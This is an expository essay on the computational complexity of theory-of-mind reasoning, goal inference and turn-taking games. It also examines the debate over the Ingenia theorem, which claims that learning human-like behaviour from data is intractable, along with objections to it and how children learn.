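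Many researchers suspect that theory of mind takes more computation than a brain can do. The psychologist Ian Apperly pointed out that a person may have any number of beliefs, and any of them might matter when we predict what that person will do. Others attribute the difficulty to nesting, as in beliefs about other people's beliefs. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) examines whether nesting is what makes the problem hard.

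### Keeping track of who believes what

Dynamic epistemic logic represents beliefs using a set of possible situations and links between them. Each link is labelled with a person's name and leads from one situation to another that the person would consider possible if the first were the actual one. A person believes something if it is true in every situation their links lead to from the actual one.

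A standard test for young children is a story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally think it is? At first there is only one situation, with the marble in the basket. The event that follows has two versions: Anne moves the marble, or it stays where it is. Anne knows which version happened, and Sally assumes that the marble stayed. To update the model, we combine each situation with each version of the event:

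| Situation | Marble | Anne considers possible | Sally considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | in the box | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | in the basket | 2 | 2 |

Sally's link from situation 1 leads only to situation 2, so she believes the marble is in the basket. To answer a second-order question, we follow two links. Anne's link from situation 1 leads back to situation 1, and Sally's link leads from there to situation 2, so Anne believes that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket.

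Szymanik and Verbrugge discuss a harder example, the muddy children puzzle. Ann, Ben and Cara have been playing outside, and Ben and Cara have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, and asks anyone who knows that they are muddy to step forward. Nobody moves. He asks again, and Ben and Cara step forward.

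Each child is either clean or muddy, which gives eight possible situations. The father's remark rules out the one where everybody is clean. When nobody moves, the children can also rule out the three situations with exactly one muddy child, because that child would have seen two clean faces and stepped forward. Four situations remain. Ben sees that Ann is clean and Cara is muddy, which fits only one of these, the one where he is muddy too. Cara reasons in the same way. Ann sees two muddy faces, which fits two of the four situations, so she stays where she is.

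Listing every combination of muddy and clean children gives more than a million situations for 20 children. Nina Gierasimczuk and Jakub Szymanik found a representation of the puzzle that needs only $2n+1$ elements for $n$ children, or 41 for 20. The children's identities don't matter, so the representation only has to include the possible counts. The total number of muddy children can take $n+1$ values, and the number that any one child sees can take $n$.

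### Why the general problem is PSPACE-complete

Van de Pol and colleagues studied the general problem of deciding, from a starting situation and a list of events, whether a given statement about people's beliefs is true. They proved that it is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with polynomial memory and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. So no polynomial-time algorithm solves it for every story unless P equals PSPACE.

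The muddy children can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose that $n$ children run past a puddle one after another, and each may or may not get splashed. A list of $n$ short events then produces $2^n$ situations. Now take just Ann and Ben, before their father has spoken, and consider two statements:

- "Ann thinks it possible that Ben is sure that at least one of them is muddy." This is true. Ann can't see her own forehead, so for all she knows she is muddy, and in that case Ben can see the mud.
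- "Ann is sure that Ben is sure that at least one of them is muddy." This is false. For all Ann knows she is clean, and then Ben, who can't see his own forehead, can't rule out that they are both clean.

A child "thinks it possible" that a claim is true if we can choose a state of the child's forehead that makes it true, and "is sure" if the claim holds in both states. A long chain of these phrases is like a game in which one player tries to make a claim true and the other tries to make it false. Deciding which player can force a win in such games is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

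### Is nesting to blame?

The proof uses statements with one level of nesting per child, but the problem is NP-hard even with one person and one level of nesting. Take the light-bulb version of 3-SAT from the previous section, and suppose Ann knows that somebody has set all the switches in another room, but not how. Deciding whether every bulb could be lit, as far as she knows, means solving 3-SAT.

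Deep nesting can also be easy to represent. *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates* (Bolander and Lequen, 2022) uses the example of two generals who will attack only if each is sure that the other will. They communicate by a messenger who might be captured. When the first message arrives, the second general knows the plan. When the reply arrives, the first general knows that the second knows, and so on. Each delivery adds a level of nesting but only one situation to the model. Ten deliveries need 12 situations, whereas ten children who may have been splashed need 1,024.

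The difficulty of working out what other people think depends on how many situations the events create. With $u$ events of at most $e$ versions each, the number of situations grows by a factor of at most $e^u$. For four events with three versions each, that factor is at most 81. Van de Pol and colleagues showed that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable with $e$ and $u$ as parameters, so it is tractable when both are small.

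Limiting only the number of events, or only the number of versions of each event, does not help. In the switch example, each switch has only two settings, but there may be many switches. The opposite case has few events with many versions. Suppose $k$ strangers have entered a room, and as far as Ann knows, each could be any of $n$ people. Deciding whether they might all be friends means deciding whether the $n$ people include $k$ mutual friends, which is W[1]-hard.

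Van de Pol and colleagues considered seven parameters, which can be combined in 128 ways. They left 14 combinations open, and Bolander and Lequen settled these.

| What has to be small | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|
| depth of nesting | no |
| depth of nesting and number of people | no |
| number of events | no |
| versions per event | no |
| number of events and versions per event | yes |
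| number of people, facts and events, length of the question, and length of the conditions under which an event can happen | yes |

The only tractable combinations are the 34, out of 128, that include everything in one of the last two rows. The negative results assume, as usual, that P ≠ NP or that FPT ≠ W[1].

The depth in the table is that of the question, but Bolander and Lequen suggest that the depth of the reasoner may matter too. They considered a reasoner who tracks beliefs only to a fixed depth, and so treats situations that differ only at deeper levels as the same. For this reasoner the problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the depth and the numbers of people and facts are small, however many events there are. The reasoner gets some answers wrong, much as a young child gets Sally's belief wrong.

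This is attractive as psychology because it predicts particular mistakes, but it is a very weak guarantee of speed. For two people and two facts, the formula in the proof allows up to 4 situations at depth zero, 1,024 at depth one and more than $10^{600}$ at depth two. Ordinary stories produce far fewer, but that is because few things happen in them.

### What children find hard

Children learn to answer first-order questions much earlier than second-order ones, even when the stories have the same number of events and versions per event. The parameters that make the formal problem tractable therefore don't explain the best-known fact about how the ability develops. Van de Pol and colleagues allow that nested beliefs may be difficult for reasons other than computational complexity, such as limited working memory.

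Szymanik and Verbrugge favour the memory explanation. To answer a second-order question, a child has to keep track separately of where the marble is, where Sally thinks it is, and where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is. On one hypothesis, working memory can hold only one such intermediate result at a time, so the child has to learn to store and retrieve the others. Scores on complex memory tests, but not simple ones, predict how well children answer second-order questions.

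### Taking turns

Games in which two players take turns also require second-order reasoning. In this example, each pair gives the payoffs to players 1 and 2:

| Turn | Player | If the player stops | If the player continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (3, 2) | turn 2 |
| 2 | 2 | (4, 3) | turn 3 |
| 3 | 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 4) |

Backward induction solves such games by working back from the end. At turn 3, player 1 would stop, because 2 is more than 1. Player 2 can foresee this, so they would stop at turn 2 and get 3 instead of 1. Player 1 should therefore continue at turn 1 and end up with 4.

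This takes time polynomial in the size of the game, so the task is in P, while updating beliefs in a story is PSPACE-complete. Yet children learn to use second-order reasoning in these games a few years later than in stories, and untrained adults often play them badly. Szymanik and Verbrugge treat this mismatch as surprising. Part of it comes from how the size of each problem is measured. A game tree lists every possible course of play, but a story is a short list of events from which the reasoner has to work out the situations. If the story listed all the situations, checking a belief would take polynomial time too.

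Complexity classes can't explain why one small game takes longer than another. Szymanik, Meijering and Verbrugge (2013) looked for an explanation in the structure of the games in *Using intrinsic complexity of turn-taking games to predict participants' reaction times*. They reanalysed an experiment in which 23 students played against a computer. The players took turns opening trapdoors under a white marble, and each player's goal was for it to land in the bin with the darkest marble of their own colour. Every game had three decisions.

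One group of researchers argued that the size of a game is a poor measure of its difficulty, because a game in which one player makes all the decisions is much easier than an equally large one in which the players alternate. They proposed that people first look for their highest payoff and then ask whether they can reach it. A game should then be easier if the turn changes fewer times on the way to that payoff. Students did decide significantly faster when they could reach their highest payoff than when they couldn't.

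Starting from the highest payoff and backtracking when necessary often saves work. Across all 576 possible arrangements of payoffs, this method took three steps on average, while backward induction always took six. In games where students could reach their best payoff, their reaction times rose with the number of steps the method needed. The researchers found no such rise in the other games, which all needed six to eight steps. Backward induction would have been quicker on average for the unusually hard games they chose, but eye movements suggested that students mostly reasoned forwards anyway.

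All the games were the same size, so size can't explain these differences, and the experiment doesn't show how much size matters when it varies. The reported degrees of freedom for the main comparison, 12, would fit 13 participants rather than 23, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

The University of Miami's *Measuring Tree Complexity With Response Times* describes a much larger study, in which 6,637 people from 143 countries played 27 games on a phone app. The study used response times to define a game's complexity, so it can't independently test whether complexity predicts response times.

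### Inferring goals from actions

*How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble. He goes to the kitchen, rejects a sour apple and eats a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe such inferences as planning in reverse. Observers assume that people tend to choose actions that achieve their goals, and then apply Bayes' rule:

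$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal}),$$

where all the probabilities also depend on the surroundings. A boy who was only hungry would probably have eaten the apple, so rejecting it makes the second goal more likely. In the experiments, people watched a figure move through a maze and judged which of three marked places it was heading for. The theory accounted for the way their judgments changed as the figure moved.

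Baker and colleagues had fitted three versions of the theory to these data. Blokpoel found that all three are tractable, but too specific to allow for someone who pursues several goals at once, as the boy does. A version that allows for this is intractable. With 30 possible goals, there are more than a billion combinations. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, used fixed-parameter tractability to explain how people can still infer goals quickly. If only a few goals are possible, for example, the observer can try every combination. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) took the same approach to communication, treating any feature of a situation that makes the problem tractable as a candidate explanation of people's speed.

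A short list of goals helps only if the observer can produce it. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) argues that most studies of goal inference assume a small, fixed set of goals. This leaves open how people come up with plausible goals when there are far too many to consider them all.

### A restricted problem or the wrong theory?

One response to the PSPACE result is that people solve only a restricted version of the problem. FPT-Cognition allows an NP-hard function if the parameters that make it hard are small. Szymanik and Verbrugge conclude that belief updating meets this condition only when there are few events and few versions of each. They note that both numbers are small in the standard tests but warn that this may not be true outside the laboratory. Van de Pol and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that people seldom consider many changes or many possibilities at once,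 but say that this needs to be checked. An experimenter could test this by asking only first-order questions and increasing the number of things that might have happened while Sally was out. If the restricted theory is right, people should soon start to make mistakes.

The other response is that the logic is the wrong theory of what people do, because it assumes that everyone sees every consequence of what they know. In the example with the switches, Ann counts as considering it possible that every bulb is lit whenever some setting would light them all, even if finding that setting would take her a week. A friend predicting Ann's answer would guess that she has no idea. The logic therefore misdescribes Ann in the cases that make the problem hard. This seems the more serious objection, because limiting the number of events only hides the error. A theory of limited reasoners, such as the one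 Bolander and Lequen sketch, would at least allow for people's mistakes.

Neither response deals with Apperly's original worry. The formal problem starts with a list of the relevant events and of who could tell which version had happened. But when we wonder why a friend hasn't called, we have to decide which of the friend's many beliefs and which of the day's events are worth considering.

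## Learning human behaviour from data

Learning to copy a mind by watching it can be harder than the computation the mind performs. Someone who knows the key to a cipher can decode a message in seconds, but an observer who sees only coded and decoded messages may need centuries to work out the key. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn from observation, so training a program to behave like a person is intractable even if thinking itself is tractable.

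### An engineer with perfect data

In one thought experiment, an engineer, Dr Ingenia, wants to build a human-like program by machine learning. She has a source that supplies as many examples as she asks for. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of $n$ binary digits, with something a person might do in it. The source draws examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which determines how often each situation arises and which behaviours go with it. Her program's length cannot exceed a limit $K$, which represents her available memory.

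The program doesn't have to be very human-like. Suppose a situation is a question, the program can choose among 1,000 replies, and a person might give any of 20 of them. A random choice is right 2 per cent of the time, so the program has to do noticeably better than 2 per cent. In general, the problem, which the researchers call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program $A$ such that

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n),$$

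where $B$ is the set of all behaviours and $B_s$ contains those a person might show in situation $s$. The margin $\varepsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. With 1,000-digit situations and $d = 1$, a tenth of a percentage point is enough. The learning method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

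Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has error-free data and may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. They assume that human behaviour comes from a computation, so a suitable program exists. They also allow that program to run in polynomial time, which makes their result compatible with the Tractable Cognition thesis. They chose these favourable conditions to get a lower bound on the task's difficulty. If the task is intractable for Dr Ingenia, they reason, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data.

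### Telling perfection from chance

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which builds on a theorem that Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. The input is a source of strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a size limit $k$. The solver knows in advance that one of two cases holds, and has to decide which:

- Some fast program of size at most $k$ gets every label right.
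- No program of size at most $k$, fast or slow, beats a coin toss by more than $1/2^{n^{1-\delta}}$, where $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. For strings of 1,000 digits and $\delta = 0.1$, that margin is less than 1 in $10^{150}$.

If somebody had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning, they could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour, and set $K = k$.
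2. Run the learning method many times on fresh examples, which produces many programs.
3. Test each program on further examples and keep the most accurate one.
4. If that program beats a coin toss by a noticeable margin, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

A good program exists in the perfect case but not in the chance case. In the perfect case, each run therefore has some chance of finding a program that predicts better than a coin flip. Even if that chance is only 1 in 100, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1 per cent. If the best program is right 51 per cent of the time, 100,000 test examples are more than enough to show that its accuracy isn't due to luck.

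All of these steps take polynomial time, and Hirahara's theorem implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. So AI-by-Learning has no efficient method, provided that polynomial-time algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems even when they make random choices. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and almost as widely believed. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia theorem.

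### Where the difficulty comes from

Hirahara's proof hides a secret digit, called the label, in each string. It splits the label into shares for several parties, so that some groups of parties can rebuild it and other groups learn nothing about it. It then encrypts each share with one party's key, and a program can read the share only if the program contains that key.

Suppose that parties 1 and 2 can rebuild the secret together, party 3 can do it alone, and each key is 1,000 digits long. The shortest program that always gives the right label contains party 3's key and is a little over 1,000 digits long. A program too short to hold the keys of any group that can rebuild the secret can do no better than guessing. When there are many parties and complicated rules about who can rebuild the secret, it is NP-hard to find the smallest such group, or even one close to the smallest.

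A longer program is easy to find. As Hirahara points out, the scrambling is so simple that a learner with enough examples can work out a rule for the label by solving ordinary simultaneous equations. But deciding whether any rule fits within the size limit is hard.

This matters for the Ingenia theorem because real engineers have plenty of memory. The rule obtained from the equations needs about one binary digit for each binary digit of the situation. A conversation of 10,000 characters in a 30-symbol alphabet takes about 49,000 binary digits to write down, while a large language model contains many billions. An engineer with that much memory could learn every one of Hirahara's hard distributions for situations of this length, since a computer can easily solve 49,000 equations.

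Some distributions remain hard to learn even when the program may be much longer, but the evidence for this comes from cryptography. If a cipher is secure, nobody can learn to decode it efficiently from examples, however long the decoding program is. Theorists would like to base this kind of hardness on NP-hardness instead. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that one standard type of reduction can't do this unless an infinite series of complexity classes collapses, which most theorists think unlikely.

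Van Rooij and colleagues include the number of examples among the resources that would become astronomical. Their theorem limits only computing time, so it doesn't establish this. Suppose each situation has one right response and some program of at most a million digits always gives it. A program that is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time has a chance of less than $0.95^m$ of passing $m$ random examples. There are fewer than $2^{1{,}000{,}001}$ programs of that length, so after about 14 million examples there is at least a 99 per cent chance that every program that has passed them all is right at least 95 per cent of the time. A learner with unlimited time could therefore test every program on 14 million examples and keep any that passed. Efficient methods may need more examples than this. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) derives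 trade-offs between computing time and number of examples from NP-hardness.

### From the theorem to "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues consider it astronomically unlikely that any AI system built in the next few decades will resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of a mind. They call systems that seem human "decoys" and argue that these differ from people in exponentially many situations, which careful tests will show. They apply the same argument to language, reasoning and perception, since each deals with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind out of separately trained parts would not help, because if the parts were easy to learn and to combine, the whole would be easy to learn too.

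They also argue that psychologists should stop treating such systems as models of cognition. They call the practice they oppose "makeism". Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij define it in *Modern Alchemy* as any of three beliefs: that people can remake cognition in a computer, that remaking it would explain it, and that explaining it requires remaking it. The theorem is supposed to refute the first of these.

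### Which distribution is hard?

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning during the argument. It stands for human behaviour in the informal description, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time, including Hirahara's scrambled secrets. The theorem therefore shows that for every efficient learning method there is some distribution on which it fails, but the conclusion about AI requires that every efficient method fail on the human distribution.

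Guerzhoy illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nothing in the proof depends on people, so if we replaced "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs", it would show that learning to label them is intractable. Yet neural networks learned to do this well in 2012. The proof would apply equally to deciding whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. If a learner considers only rules of the form "the average is below $t$", with $t$ a whole number, it has about 256 to choose from. By the same calculation as for the million-digit programs, about 200 labelled pictures are enough.

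A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that interest us, such as short menus and everyday scenes. Guerzhoy compares overlooking this to declaring a particular satisfiability puzzle hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether the puzzle is of an easy type.

If a good program exists for a single distribution, then an efficient method of producing it also exists, because a method can ignore the data and write out that program. Nobody knows the program for human behaviour, so this method is useless to Dr Ingenia, but it satisfies the mathematical definition. Complexity theory could therefore support her critics only if they described a family of possible human behaviours varied enough to contain hard cases, and van Rooij and colleagues did not describe one.

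### Possible repairs

Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the distributions to those that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers this restriction important, but Guerzhoy argues that it excludes very little, because it still allows distributions in which people utter random strings of letters or play chess without regard to the rules.

Another repair would be to find some human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow any procedure on paper, including a secure cipher, and nobody who lacks the key can learn to predict the coded messages they write. Guerzhoy replies that leaving the key out of the data makes this an uninteresting learning problem. Other people couldn't predict those messages either, so failing to predict them wouldn't make a program any less human-like. The theorem also requires a program to beat chance only on average, so a program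 can fail completely on coded messages if it does well in ordinary conversation.

The claim that Dr Ingenia's task sets a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one has a similar weakness. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data, but harder by requiring her method to work on any distribution that a computer can sample. Unless somebody shows that the second change matters less than the first, her task may be harder than the real one.

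Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable, and he doesn't claim that human behaviour is easy to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument against inevitability holds up better than their other arguments, because a company that promises success has no proof that its method will work. But the lack of proof is no evidence that the method will fail.

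Later restatements do not fix the argument. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, warn psychologists against mistaking AI systems for minds or for theories of the mind. The main text treats the theorem as settled and doesn't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release about the article, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". This goes beyond the 2024 paper, which referred to the next few decades. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, repeats that the proof shows only that some distributions are unlearnable.

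### Built-in bias

Every learner favours some rules over others before it sees any data. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias. A learner that considers only brightness thresholds has a very strong bias, so 200 pictures are enough for it, but it would be useless for recognising cats. No-free-lunch theorems show that no bias is better than another over all possible problems taken together, so a bias helps only if it suits the problem.

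The networks that learned to label ImageNet had a bias that suits photographs. A unit connected to every pixel of a 100-by-100 picture has 10,000 connection strengths to learn. A unit in a convolutional network might connect only to a five-by-five patch, which takes 25, and the network reuses those 25 at every position. This builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Tsotsos's compact regions save work for a similar reason.

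Guerzhoy thinks that any proof about learning human behaviour would have to deal with bias, since some learner may have a bias that suits human behaviour. Engineers would still have to find that bias, as a defender of van Rooij could answer, but the theorem does not show that finding it is hard. Engineers found a bias that suits photographs by using what they knew about images and testing designs, without first learning how to learn arbitrary distributions.

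### What AI systems could do by late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems that learned largely from human writing could hold long conversations and often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. As Aaronson reported in October, an OpenAI model had also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. These abilities are strong evidence against the practical conclusion of van Rooij and colleagues that no system would come close to capacities such as language and problem-solving in the short run.

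They could fairly reply that doing a task well is different from doing it as people do. A system that proves a theorem no person could prove isn't imitating anybody, and AI systems still make mistakes that people wouldn't. But their formal standard requires only that a system do noticeably better than chance, and they claim that existing systems fail to meet even that. A language model's answer to a question is far more likely than a random string of the same length to be one that a person might give.

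None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns the hardest distributions as situations grow without limit. An AI system's performance on particular tasks can therefore neither refute nor confirm it.

The warning about explanation doesn't depend on the theorem. In the press release, Guest points out that people made tide tables long before they understood what caused the tides. A program that predicts what people say may explain as little as a tide table does. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij use porcelain to illustrate that two systems can behave alike but work differently inside. European manufacturers made bone china, which is white and translucent like Chinese porcelain but contains ash from cattle bones.

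A trained system can still be useful to a psychologist. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) defends using learning-based models to study behaviour in settings closer to ordinary life than the usual laboratory task. If a network acquires an ability from examples alone, that is also evidence against any theory that no learner could acquire it without a particular piece of built-in knowledge, though it doesn't show that children learn the same way.

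### How children manage

Children also learn from examples of human behaviour. The theorem covers any learning method, including the one a child's brain runs if the mind is a computer. So if the theorem showed that nobody can learn human behaviour efficiently from examples, it would show that children can't either.

Guerzhoy makes a related argument about human origins. If producing creatures with human language were intractable, he writes, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. A simpler explanation is that evolution never had to solve the general problem. It had to produce only one kind of mind, which nobody had specified in advance.

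Children can succeed, as networks do with photographs, because their bias suits what they have to learn. The people they copy have brains like theirs. A child might fail to learn most distributions that a computer can sample, including Hirahara's secrets, and still become a normal adult.

Linguists faced a similar puzzle after 1967, when E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about learning a language from example sentences. Suppose the possible languages include every finite set of sentences and also one infinite language that contains them all. A learner who eventually decides that the language is infinite will be wrong if it consists only of the sentences heard so far, and a learner who never decides this will be wrong if the language is infinite. So no method can learn all of these languages. Since children do learn to talk, many linguists concluded that they consider only some of the possible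 languages.

Besides collecting examples, children ask questions, and adults answer them. Asking questions can make learning much easier, even when the thing to be learned is as simple as a finite automaton. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can identify an unknown finite automaton in polynomial time if it can ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string and can get a counterexample whenever it guesses wrong. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later showed that learning finite automata from random examples alone is as hard as breaking certain ciphers. Dr Ingenia receives random examples and can't ask what a person would do in a situation of her choosing, so she is worse off than a child in this respect.

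People can learn without new observations, for instance by noticing a consequence of something they already knew. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls this learning by thinking and finds many of the same capacities in large language models. The theorem still applies to this kind of learning, because the learning method it covers includes any amount of thinking about the examples.

The amount of data children need may reveal more about their learning bias than the theorem does. A child hears millions of words a year, while the largest language models train on trillions. The comparison is rough because children also see, touch and act, but it suggests that a child's bias suits human language much better than a language model's does.
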